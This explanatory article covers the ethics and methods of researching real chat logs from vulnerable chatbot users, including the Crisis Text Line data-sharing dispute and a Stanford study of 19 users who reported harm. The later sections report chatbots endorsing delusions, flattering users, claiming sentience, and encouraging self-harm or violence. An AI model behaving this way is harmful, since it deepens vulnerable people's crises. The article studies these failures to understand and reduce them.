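# Research on real chat logs from vulnerable chatbot users: ethics and methods

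## What chat logs are and how researchers obtain them

A chat log is the stored text of a person's conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, along with times and model names where the service kept them. Interest in chat logs grew in 2025, when journalists described people who had developed delusions, and in some cases died, after long and intensive exchanges with a chatbot. Clinicians and computer scientists wanted to read these conversations. Most chat logs are private and stored on company servers, so researchers have had to obtain them indirectly, and the method they use limits what they can conclude.

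Much of the work concerns vulnerable users, people whose age, illness or current crisis raises their risk of harm from a chatbot or from the research itself. They include teenagers and people with depression, psychosis, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, would add people with eating disorders, body dysmorphia or neurodivergence. They also want studies of people who show no vulnerability at the outset, since some of them may also be harmed.

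### What a log contains and what it omits

The fullest logs come from a service's own export function. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user who requests a copy receives a ZIP file with the chat history and other account data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected such files from 300 people. The conversation records held every prompt and reply, the time of each message and the model that answered. Other files held the user's ratings of replies, a list of chats shared with other people, and documents or images. The researchers chose not to collect the file containing the user's name, phone number and email address.

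Exports don't include deleted chats. ChatGPT removes these from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erases them within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats don't enter the history unless the user saves them. An export also covers only one account or workspace, so a person who uses ChatGPT at work, Claude at home and a companion app at night leaves three partial records. These gaps matter more in this field than in most, because people may delete out of shame the conversations a psychiatrist would most want to see.

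Logs of dictated messages also lack the speaker's tone of voice. ChatGPT turns dictation into text that the user can edit before sending, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* page, so someone reading the log cannot hear whether the speaker was crying or joking. Some logs also lack the chatbot's instructions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used donated transcripts from Character.AI, where users create their own characters, but the transcripts did not include the characters' settings. Those settings matter because a cruel reply from a villain the user wrote means something different from the same reply from a default assistant.

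The largest omission from chat logs is the user's life outside the chat, including sleep, medication, drug use, arguments and daily contact with family. Morrin and colleagues write, "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript." Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and two people in very different states can type similar sentences.

### Routes to the logs

In data donation, people export their own records and give them to researchers. European data protection law helps by entitling people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. However, donors are volunteers and may select which chats to share. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers accepted only people with at least 50 chatbot conversations, and they acknowledge that donors could have omitted some conversations.

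Lawsuits make public chat logs that nobody would have volunteered. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, and the court filings quote parts of his conversations with ChatGPT. Such cases are few and extreme, and lawyers choose which parts of the logs to quote.

Companies can also analyse their own traffic, of which they have the widest view. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that companies publish only summary figures, which outsiders cannot re-analyse. In a partnership, a company lets selected outside researchers work with its data. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that advised the Raine family's lawyers, objects that partnerships are one-off, depend on inside contacts and require researchers to trust that the data are complete. It would prefer a shared system open to many researchers.

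Public chats are the easiest to get. WildChat, a large open collection, comes from a chatbot service whose users knew that others would see their conversations, and *ShareChat* (2025) draws on the public share links of five commercial chatbots. Both include only people who were willing to let others see their chats, and these people may have written differently for an audience. Leaked chats might avoid that problem, but the people in them never agreed to publication or research.

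### Real and simulated conversations

Because of these obstacles, many researchers simulate the user instead. One language model plays a person with a set profile, the chatbot under test replies, and another model or a clinician scores the exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six conversational intents, such as seeking validation for a belief. Simulation puts nobody's privacy at risk and harms no patients. Simulated users can also react to each new chatbot's replies, which is impossible with a real log because the person's messages answered the replies they received at the time.

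The weakness of simulated users is that they may not be realistic. The researchers say their 30 profiles are approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit posts because it had no chatbot conversations from those same people. Clinicians can help assess realism, and in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) they compared candidate simulators without knowing which model had produced which conversation. But it is unclear what clinicians should compare the simulators with. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, and that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

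*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real dialogues with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also tended to disclose more about themselves, give more praise and cause less friction, so a chatbot could look better in testing than it would in use. However, the tasks were mostly practical, such as job applications and travel plans, and mental health was one of sixteen domains. Researchers have largely not measured how much a simulated person in crisis differs from a real one.

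Simulated conversations can also be much shorter than real ones. Those in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran to 20 turns, which its researchers call far shorter than many real sessions. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They replayed parts of these to newer models and scored the next reply. When they included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, an increase that a short script would have missed.

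Replay also reproduces the original chats imperfectly. When the team gave GPT-4o these histories again, it produced delusional content in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some of the drop was inevitable because the team had selected harmful stretches. The rest may be due to information missing from the logs, such as the original chatbot's hidden instructions and memory of earlier chats.

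### Three separate questions

Discussion of chatbots and mental health often runs three questions together:

- What happens inside conversations that end badly?
- How often do signs of crisis appear among users?
- How often does a chatbot make someone worse than they would otherwise have been?

Researchers can largely describe harmful conversations from a few logs. To count signs of crisis, they need a defined group of users and a way to find the signs. To learn how often chatbots make people worse, they need a defined group, a record of what happened to its members, and some idea of how those people would have fared without the chatbot.

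Readers can easily mistake a count of users who show signs of illness for a count of users harmed. OpenAI's best-known figure, reported in October 2025, is that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) estimates that, with 800 million weekly users, this came to about half a million people. Some of them were surely ill before they used the chatbot, and it may have helped some. Other users may have been harmed without typing anything a classifier would detect. The figure therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people harmed.

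Mara, an invented user, is a 29-year-old bookkeeper. In March she starts asking a chatbot late at night about repeating numbers in her clients' invoices. In the second week she writes that the numbers carry messages for her, and the chatbot replies that few people would have spotted the pattern. By the third week she is sending 200 messages a night. The log ends after she mentions that she has stopped taking her tablets.

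From that log, a researcher can establish that Mara raised the idea before the chatbot did, that the chatbot affirmed it in most of its replies, and that it suggested a doctor once and dropped the subject when she objected. These facts describe a conversation that looks harmful, but they don't establish whether the chatbot made her worse. She may have stopped taking her tablets in February, with an episode already under way, in which case the 200 messages a night are partly a symptom. Or the chatbot's praise may have turned a passing worry into a conviction. The log also doesn't show why the conversation ended, since she might have gone into hospital or simply lost interest. Her medical record would settle some of these questions, but it would not show how she would have fared that spring without a chatbot.

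Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradict medical advice. Because he also had a drug-induced illness, researchers cannot tell from the excerpts how much the chatbot contributed to his condition.

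Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians collect transcripts from consenting patients and link them to hospital admissions, medication changes and episodes of self-harm, which would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Linking the records would help show the order of events, but it would not by itself show whether chatbot use worsened the illness or the illness led people to use the chatbot. That would require a comparison group or an experiment, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that assigned people in crisis to a chatbot expected to harm them.

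### The terms behind the numbers

Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition during a stated period. It is calculated by dividing the number of cases (the numerator) by the number of people in the group (the denominator). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of one American medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use among 215,712 patients, a prevalence of 0.013%. The 215,712 were people in mental health care, whether or not they used a chatbot, so the result is not a rate per chatbot user.

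Selection bias arises when the people in a sample differ from those outside it in ways that affect the result. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers asked Character.AI users to donate their chats, and users with higher well-being were less likely to do so. Treating the donated chats as typical would therefore make Character.AI users seem unhappier than they are.

Most large chat logs are too long to read, so researchers use an LLM annotator, a language model that labels messages by a written codebook. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used one to label 391,562 messages, and it flagged 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69, so the annotator's precision, the share of flagged messages that were labeled correctly, was 85%. Its recall, the share of all suicidal messages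 that it found, can't be calculated from the flagged messages alone. Recall would be 69% if the logs held 100 suicidal messages and 23% if they held 300.

Raising precision usually lowers recall. The annotator scored each message from 0 to 10, and for messages about harm the team counted only scores of 9 or more, which raises precision but misses more true cases. Low precision inflates a count. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted donated chats by purpose, precision for emotional or reflective chats was only 0.35, so about two in three chats given that label did not belong there. They treat their raw share of such chats as an upper bound. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them.

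Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Suppose two readers each mark one message in ten as suicidal. If they marked at random, they would agree on 82% of messages, mostly because both would leave the same messages unmarked. If they agree on 91%, that exceeds chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.5. In the study of 391,562 messages, kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority of human readers, slightly below the 0.613 among the readers themselves, who often disagreed.

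### What an ethics committee does

At universities and hospitals, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews plans for research on people before a study begins. Its members ask what could go wrong for participants, whether people will understand what they are agreeing to, who will see the data and when the researchers will destroy it. They can demand changes or refuse approval. In some circumstances they can also waive the consent requirement, as the Vanderbilt board did for Bergson and colleagues, who used existing records. Research on vulnerable users raises harder questions, including whether a person in the middle of a delusion can consent and what a researcher must do on finding a suicide plan in a log.

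The committee influences small practical rules. At their board's suggestion, Karnam and colleagues must delete their donated chats within three years of the project's end. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' full ChatGPT histories, the consent form stated that the main risk was a breach of confidentiality through the content of the chats. It also stated that students could withdraw, but that the researchers could not delete a history once donated because, to protect anonymity, they would keep no link between the person and the file.

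Consent also covers only the person who gives it. In the chats that Karnam and colleagues collected, 12.8% of exchanges contained information about the user's family or friends, who had not consented.

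## Crisis Text Line and consent through terms of service

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, offers free support by text message at any hour from trained human volunteers. It had built up a large store of these conversations before researchers began collecting chatbot logs from people in crisis. Because the counsellors are human, the conversations don't show how chatbots affect people, but they raise the same problem of consent. The charity held private messages from people in crisis and relied on its terms of service for permission to share them.

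### How the messages reached Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line opened in August 2013. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service's volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people by January 2018. The charity kept the transcripts, the times and area codes, and a survey in which counsellors recorded the problems raised and the referrals they had made. It needed stored messages to run the service, since a texter might return hours later. It also used them to train volunteers and to decide whom to answer first when too many people wrote at once.

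Universities also wanted the messages, and in 2016 the charity began an 18-month trial of sharing them, which cost about $900,000. Its chief data scientist chaired a 15-member ethics committee that helped write the rules. Each research team needed approval from a university IRB. The team then received only the variables it needed, without names, addresses or other direct identifiers, and worked on a remote machine that blocked copying and export. Before every conversation, the charity sent texters a link to its terms of service, where they could read about the programme.

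Crisis Text Line's page for researchers at first promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever", as quoted in Reierson (2024), *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. The promise was gone from the website by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company run by the charity's chief executive, was founded in November 2017 and planned to sell customer service software. In January 2018 it obtained a licence to use de-identified transcripts.

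The charity kept a significant stake in Loris and hoped for income from it. The technology scholar danah boyd was on the board and voted for the plan. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) writes that the board gave Loris controlled access to scrubbed data, on terms modelled on those for researchers. She hoped that if a company taught more people to handle distress, fewer would need a crisis line.

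Tim Reierson volunteered as a counsellor from April 2020 to August 2021, so the data included his words. He began campaigning against the arrangement in August 2021. In his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, he describes an email in which boyd told him that the organisation had already considered the issue and that his actions could cause harm. In November 2021 he wrote a 13-page letter about the 2019 paper, and later condensed the letter into his published commentary.

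Reierson objects that giving people a link to terms of service does not obtain their consent to research, especially if they are in an active crisis. Children used the line, but the paper barely discussed them. The volunteers were also research subjects, and he doubts that they gave informed consent. The paper also described safeguards for non-commercial sharing without mentioning that the charity had since licensed transcripts to a company.

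The charity and the paper's authors dispute parts of this. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to "Commentary on 'Protecting User Privacy'"*, Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, writes that volunteers had accepted a general policy disclosing research use, and that Loris did not exist during the trial. In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues add that nobody on the data advisory board knew about Loris. That clears the academic advisers of hiding the arrangement, but it also means the committee set up to protect texters had no say in the most contentious use of their messages.

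The sharing ended soon after Politico reported on it on 28 January 2022. The charity first defended its data scrubbing in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, citing the 2019 paper, although that paper dealt only with non-commercial research. The following Monday, Federal Communications Commission member Brendan Carr asked the charity to stop, and it announced the end of the arrangement that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said that Loris had accessed no data since the beginning of 2020 and that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data it held. Trujillo adds that the charity never made money from the arrangement.

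In her account of the affair, boyd wrote, "A ToS is not consent." She had always assumed that no texter would read the terms. She still defended using past conversations to train counsellors and for academic research, because each texter benefits from what the charity learned from earlier ones. But she wrote that, in hindsight, she would have voted against the Loris arrangement. Her argument is more candid than claiming that texters agreed, but it means that every use of the messages needs a justification other than consent.

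The charity's terms are still broad. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), people agree to the terms by starting a conversation, and the charity may share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". The policy now opens with a plain summary. Texters can have their conversations erased by sending DELETE, but they cannot recall anonymised data that the charity has already shared.

### What an acute crisis does to consent

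For consent to be valid, people must know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to understand and weigh the choice. According to the Federal Register's (2024) summary, US rules require researchers to seek consent only where people have enough opportunity to discuss and consider taking part.

A crisis line can hardly meet the first requirement by linking to its terms. Someone who is thinking of suicide wants a reply, and has to get past the legal page to reach a counsellor. Even someone who read the early terms carefully would have learned that the charity shared data with "trusted researchers", but nothing about customer service software. Shorter terms would help, but people would still have to read them during a crisis, when reading is hardest.

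Consent is less voluntary because the service and the research are bundled. A texter who rejects the policy may not use the line, which leaves little choice for someone with no one else to turn to. Trujillo reports that about two-thirds of texters who answer the charity's survey have no access to professional mental health support. A service could remove this pressure by helping people whether or not they allow research.

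Capacity to consent varies from person to person. Suicidal thoughts alone do not remove it, and a blanket rule that people in crisis cannot decide for themselves would be wrong and insulting. But panic, alcohol, mania or psychosis can make it hard to keep the facts in mind or to imagine regretting a choice later. A person who loses capacity can regain it within hours.

Delusions further complicate consent in chatbot research. Mara, the invented bookkeeper who finds messages in her invoices, might agree eagerly in her third week because she thinks the world needs to see her discovery. She would understand that researchers will read her log, but not that they want it as a possible record of illness, which is the fact most likely to change her answer.

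### When researchers may skip asking

The main US rules are the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, known as the Common Rule. They cover research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so a company that studies its own users' messages with its own money often falls outside them. They define a "human subject" as a living person whom the researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. A study of old messages that the researcher receives without identifiers may therefore involve no human subjects.

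Even when researchers handle identifiable records, the rules exempt the reuse of existing information if it is publicly available, or if researchers record it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, never contact the people and never try to re-identify them. This exemption also covers children's data, which weakens Reierson's objection about minors legally, but not ethically.

Where no exemption applies, an IRB can still waive consent. The criteria reproduced by Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College and in Columbia University's *Waiver or Alteration of the Elements of Consent* come to this:

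- the research carries no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or a routine examination;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable data, they could not practicably use anything else;
- the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare;
- researchers give people further information afterwards, where appropriate.

In their reply to Reierson, Pisani and colleagues rely heavily on IRBs to protect minors and other vulnerable people. They also note that IRBs often decide that work on data without identifiers is not human subjects research. The IRB then does not have to apply the Common Rule's extra safeguards for people with impaired decision-making. Much crisis-line research may therefore get no IRB review beyond the decision that a full review is unnecessary.

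European law is stricter by default, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, but free text about someone's life may not qualify as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains these rules in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft it opened for comment until 25 June 2026.

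According to the draft, the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The researcher still needs a legal basis, such as a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, which can include commercial research. For health data, the researcher also needs explicit consent or a national or EU law that permits the use, unless the person has "manifestly made public" the data. People can normally demand erasure, but researchers may refuse if erasure would make the study impossible or seriously impair it and they have proper safeguards.

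### The arguments over a waiver

The best argument for waiving consent is that asking for it may defeat the purpose of the research. An anonymous service has no way to find people again, and a consent form at the start could put off someone who needs help quickly. People in the worst state may be the least likely to answer, so a study limited to those who agreed could miss the conversations that matter most.

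Asking for consent can bias the sample if people who had bad experiences refuse more often. Suppose 1,000 people contact a crisis line and 200 of them leave feeling worse. If 10% of those 200 agree to share their messages, compared with 40% of the others, researchers receive 340 conversations, of which 20 ended badly. They would report a rate of about 6% when the true rate was 20%. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as it did when Character.AI users with higher well-being were less willing to donate their chats. Without data on the people who refused, researchers cannot tell the direction of the bias.

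Opponents of waivers can answer that secrecy puts the service at risk. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting if a message told them that their conversation would help a subsidiary build customer support tools. If many would stop, the arrangement worked only because they did not know about it. If people later hear of it and stop seeking help, the harm could outweigh anything learned from the research. Nobody in the dispute measured how many people stayed away, so this harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

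A waiver also leaves people with no protection if the organisation changes its plans. Crisis Text Line went from saying "never" to granting a commercial licence in under two years, and texters had no reason to check its website. De-identification does not fully solve this, since it is imperfect and people may object to a use even if nobody can trace the words back to them. In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, an editorial in the journal that published the paper, Eysenbach (2025) suggests that the charity's "cardinal mistake" was to assume that people content with non-commercial research would accept commercial use.

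The case for waiving consent is therefore good when researchers count patterns inside a secure system, for a purpose that could help later callers, and under review by people with no stake in the result. The case is poor for Loris, because the company did not need a complete sample of people in crisis to build customer service software, and the expected benefit went largely to other businesses.

### Asking later or in stages

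One remedy is to ask for consent again once the person has recovered. Emergency doctors do something similar when they enrol an unconscious patient in a trial and seek consent after the patient wakes. Crisis Text Line could try this, since it receives texters' phone numbers and may already ask for permission to follow up. But a parent or violent partner might read a message about the texter's recent suicidal crisis, and some texters will have changed numbers or died.

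Many people asked for consent after a chat will not reply. Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, cite a study in which only 33% of chat users completed a survey, and warn that people with better outcomes may be more likely to respond. Asking for consent later could therefore reintroduce the selection bias that a waiver avoids. Researchers could still count de-identified messages unless the person objects, but quote someone's words or link them to medical records only if the person explicitly agrees.

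This approach suits chatbot logs better than anonymous helpline logs, because the user often has an account and can still read the conversation. Once recovered, Mara could reread her log before deciding. But rereading it might upset her, and recovery is hard to define for an illness that comes and goes. A person who still holds the delusion would also receive the request, and might answer it for the same mistaken reasons as before.

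The EDPB draft accepts broad consent, in which people agree to a field of research whose details are not yet known, and dynamic consent, in which they decide on each project as it arises. A crisis service could combine the two in stages by mentioning research in one plain sentence at the start of the chat, asking for consent when the conversation is over, and asking again later about specific projects. This gives people more control, but some will drop out at each extra question. People may also find it hard to refuse right after a counsellor has helped them, because they feel grateful.

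Other protections work without individual consent. In a 2024 paper summarised by Eysenbach, Herington, Li and Pisani argue that de-identification may not be enough to justify waiving consent in digital mental health. They ask researchers to produce socially valuable knowledge, be open about data use, allow withdrawal and give stakeholders a say in the design. Pisani was also the lead author of the 2019 paper, so the case seems to have moved at least one defender towards a stricter standard.

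### How crisis-chat researchers handle consent now

Three recent studies of human-staffed services still rely on terms or general notices. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German service for people up to 25, to train and test a model that detects suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They say they obtained informed consent through the terms of service. They excluded users who were under 14 or whose age was unknown because of concerns about consent. The age limit is a safeguard, but it does not show that a distressed 15-year-old read the terms.

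*Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* (ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of help seekers with that of counsellors in 71,148 chats from the Dutch 113 suicide prevention service. Under the service's terms and conditions, people who take part in a chat approve its use for research. An IRB at Indiana University reviewed the study, the raw data stayed in a protected environment at 113, and the researchers reported only aggregate results. These controls probably protect users better than the clause in the terms does.

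Mazzer and colleagues say more plainly that they had no opportunity to seek specific consent because the users are anonymous, although Lifeline Australia tells users that it may use their data for research. A university ethics committee approved the work, and the transcripts stayed in an environment that Lifeline owns and manages. Describing this as notice without individual consent is more accurate than treating acceptance of the terms as informed consent, and it lets readers judge whether the other safeguards are sufficient.

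Although the Australian team did not seek consent, its sample was still incomplete. Lifeline supplied all 20,569 chats that its staff answered over three months, and the researchers kept the 6,618 in which the user had sent at least ten messages. This excluded about two-thirds of the contacts, including people who may have left because the chat was not helping. In the remaining chats, words of distress were much less common in the last third of the conversation than in the first. This shows how longer conversations develop, but not how everyone who contacted the service fared.

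boyd recalls that even Crisis Text Line itself often did not know whether someone who had been attempting suicide survived the night, because emergency responders did not necessarily report back. Finding out would require outcome linkage, which needs identities and is therefore much harder to justify without consent.

### Chatbot conversations found in public

Collections of public chatbot logs seem to avoid this problem because anyone can read them. WildChat, a dataset released in 2024, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Users got free access through a website in return for agreeing that the researchers could collect and publish their chats. This is much closer to consent than sending someone in crisis a link to terms of service, because the exchange was the site's stated purpose and most users could have gone elsewhere.

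WildChat's users still agreed before they knew what they would write. Someone might accept the terms to get help with an essay and describe a suicide plan an hour later, when their earlier agreement is a poor guide to their wishes. The offer of free access may also have more influence on someone who cannot afford a subscription. Researchers studying vulnerable users would do well to treat the agreement as permission for general analysis and to take extra care with conversations that turn into crises.

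Using shared ChatGPT links in research is harder to defend. ChatGPT users can create a web link to a conversation, and for a time in 2025 they could also tick a box that let search engines find it. That July, Fast Company reported that thousands of these conversations were appearing in Google results, some of them about mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, but the Internet Archive preserved copies of shared conversations, and The Washington Post later analysed 47,000 of them.

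Some of these users surely wanted an audience. Others probably meant to show a chat to one friend and misread the box, or forgot that the link existed. The Common Rule treats both groups the same, because its exemption applies to publicly available information whether or not the person understood that it would be public. The European test comes closer to the ethical question, since the person must have "manifestly" made the data public. Bioethics researchers at the University of Toulouse, commenting on the EDPB draft, want even this route to be used only in exceptional cases and with a justification.

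A chat's being public therefore does not imply consent to research. At most, it shows that someone allowed others to read the text, and even that may not be true of an indexed link. Researchers can reduce the harm by reporting counts and by paraphrasing, since searching for an exact quotation may turn up the full conversation. They can also check whether a link still works. Deleting a shared chat is the clearest available sign that a user does not want strangers to read it, and that choice still stands if an archived copy exists.

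## The Stanford study of 19 users who reported harm

In a study led from Stanford University, people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them offered their chat logs to researchers, unlike the people whose shared ChatGPT links turned up in search results. Moore and colleagues used these logs to study delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms them. The term is a description, not a diagnosis. Donating a log to a study of harm is much closer to real consent than accepting terms of service. But the study had only 19 users, and the researchers chose all of them because they had reported harm.

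### How the logs reached the researchers

From September 2025 to January 2026, the team ran an IRB-approved online survey to recruit volunteers for research on how chatbots interact with users and whether they sometimes cause harm unintentionally. Respondents could describe their experience, give their age and gender, and upload their chat logs. Every question was optional. The recruitment page of SPIRALS, the research project behind the study, has a more direct question, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?"

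More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the project had identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs, and it did not share ages or genders. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their cases, and their reporting corroborated the events described in the logs, a check that an anonymous survey lacks. But these referrals also tilt the sample towards cases dramatic enough to make the news.

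The researchers then dropped logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse, such as images, and logs without apparent signs of delusion. They don't say how many logs they dropped for the last reason, so readers cannot tell how many people reported some other kind of harm. All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers selected for them, so this is not a finding of the study.

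The final sample has 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation. The largest log has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and the two largest together make up 48%. The smallest log has 125 messages. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 12%.

The sample is unlikely to include people who still believe the chatbot revealed a cosmic truth, since they have little reason to answer a notice about harmful experiences, or people who deleted their chats, since they have nothing to upload. The researchers write that four participants gave their age and gender, although their table lists five. Either number is too small to show how the group compares with chatbot users in general.

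### Turning messages into codes

Five of the researchers read the first three logs in full and listed recurring themes. They also drew on psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic criteria, and a psychiatrist on the team guided the revisions. They drafted 53 codes, or labels for kinds of message, and kept 28 that seemed worrying and were reasonably common. The code for delusional thinking, for example, covers sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. It excludes fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology or the major religions.

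Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM, then annotated the messages using the codes. It received each message along with the three before it, copied out the words that supported its decision, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required at least 9 for messages about harm and a few other codes.

The annotator saw only three earlier messages as context, although a role-play in these logs can run for weeks. The researchers repeatedly revised their instructions to help it separate role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. In one case, it labelled a chatbot's plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, when the user seems to have been threatening self-harm.

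### Checking the annotator

To test the labels, the team drew 560 messages, 20 for each code, with ten that the annotator had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the annotator's answer. The overall kappa was 0.566 for the annotator and 0.613 among the researchers, but agreement varied widely by code. The annotator's kappa was 0.898 on whether a chatbot expressed romantic interest and 0.028, hardly better than chance, on whether it expressed platonic affinity. Among the researchers, kappa ranged from 0.933 on whether a user felt isolated to slightly below zero on two codes. All of these figures are rough because there were only 20 messages per code.

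The choice of messages also inflates the annotator's recall. The annotator found 96% of the true matches among the 560 messages, but half of those messages were in the test because it had flagged them. Among the 280 random messages, it found 19 of the 25 matches that the humans found, or 76%. It also flagged 30 messages that the humans rejected, for a total of 49 matches compared with the humans' 25. This suggests that many of the study's raw counts are too high. But these figures combine 28 very different codes, so the error for any one code could be larger or smaller.

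Because suicidal and violent messages are sensitive, two researchers read every message flagged as either. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, a precision of 62% for the violent ones. The paper lists a recall of 100% for suicidal thoughts, but none of the ten random messages for that code was suicidal, so the annotator had none to miss. The researchers' review covered only flagged messages and couldn't measure how many others the annotator missed, so 69 is a minimum for these logs. The codebook counts only explicit present or future intent, which excludes past attempts and many euphemisms.

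Measuring recall by reading messages at random would be slow, because only about one in 2,600 of the users' messages is confirmed as suicidal. It would be quicker to sample messages that the annotator scored between, say, 4 and 8, where missed cases should be more common.

### What the logs contained

The paper's percentages are averages across the 19 users, so a log of 125 messages counts as much as one of 121,415. The table shows some of these percentages alongside the results of the human check.

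| Code | Average share of the sender's messages | Flags that people confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
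| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is among the most reliable, but the one for grand significance is much less reliable. If only 4 in 13 flags for grand significance were correct throughout the logs, the true share would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. The figures also depend on the method of averaging. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages to the average user, but in about 22% of all chatbot messages, because some of the heaviest users received far more romantic messages.

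The researchers also summarised each user's story. Nine of the 19 logs featured new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine featured a supposedly sentient AI. Six involved rituals, and two users wanted to report their discoveries to authorities. One user fell in love with a character from a screenplay after asking the chatbot to play the part. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

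More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, although the preprint's introduction puts the share above 80%. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user just said, which a good counsellor might also offer. Without logs from users who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 70% is unusual.

The researchers also looked at the three messages that followed each confirmed suicidal message. In 66.2% of the 69 cases the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings, and in 56.4% it discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to outside help. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

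The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence across the 82 violent messages. The introduction and a chart give a third of cases, but the results section gives 17%. The chart also shows that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues' online summary of the published conference paper again gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, so the 17% is almost certainly an error.

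Even the corrected figure is uncertain. People checked the users' violent messages but relied on the annotator for the replies, and in the validation they confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating violence. Flags on replies directly after a violent message are probably more reliable, and the team could check this by reading the 27 or so cases. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones, so the percentages may mostly reflect how chatbots treated a few people.

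The preprint also gives two figures for how many users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, all 19 in one passage and 15 in another. Both may be right, since 15 users sent at least five messages with that label and the other four may have sent fewer. The online summary uses 15, which is the safer figure because a single label may be a mistake, and people rejected three of the twelve labels they checked. In the researchers' summaries of the 19 stories, romantic attachment is a main theme in only three.

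### What choosing cases by outcome allows

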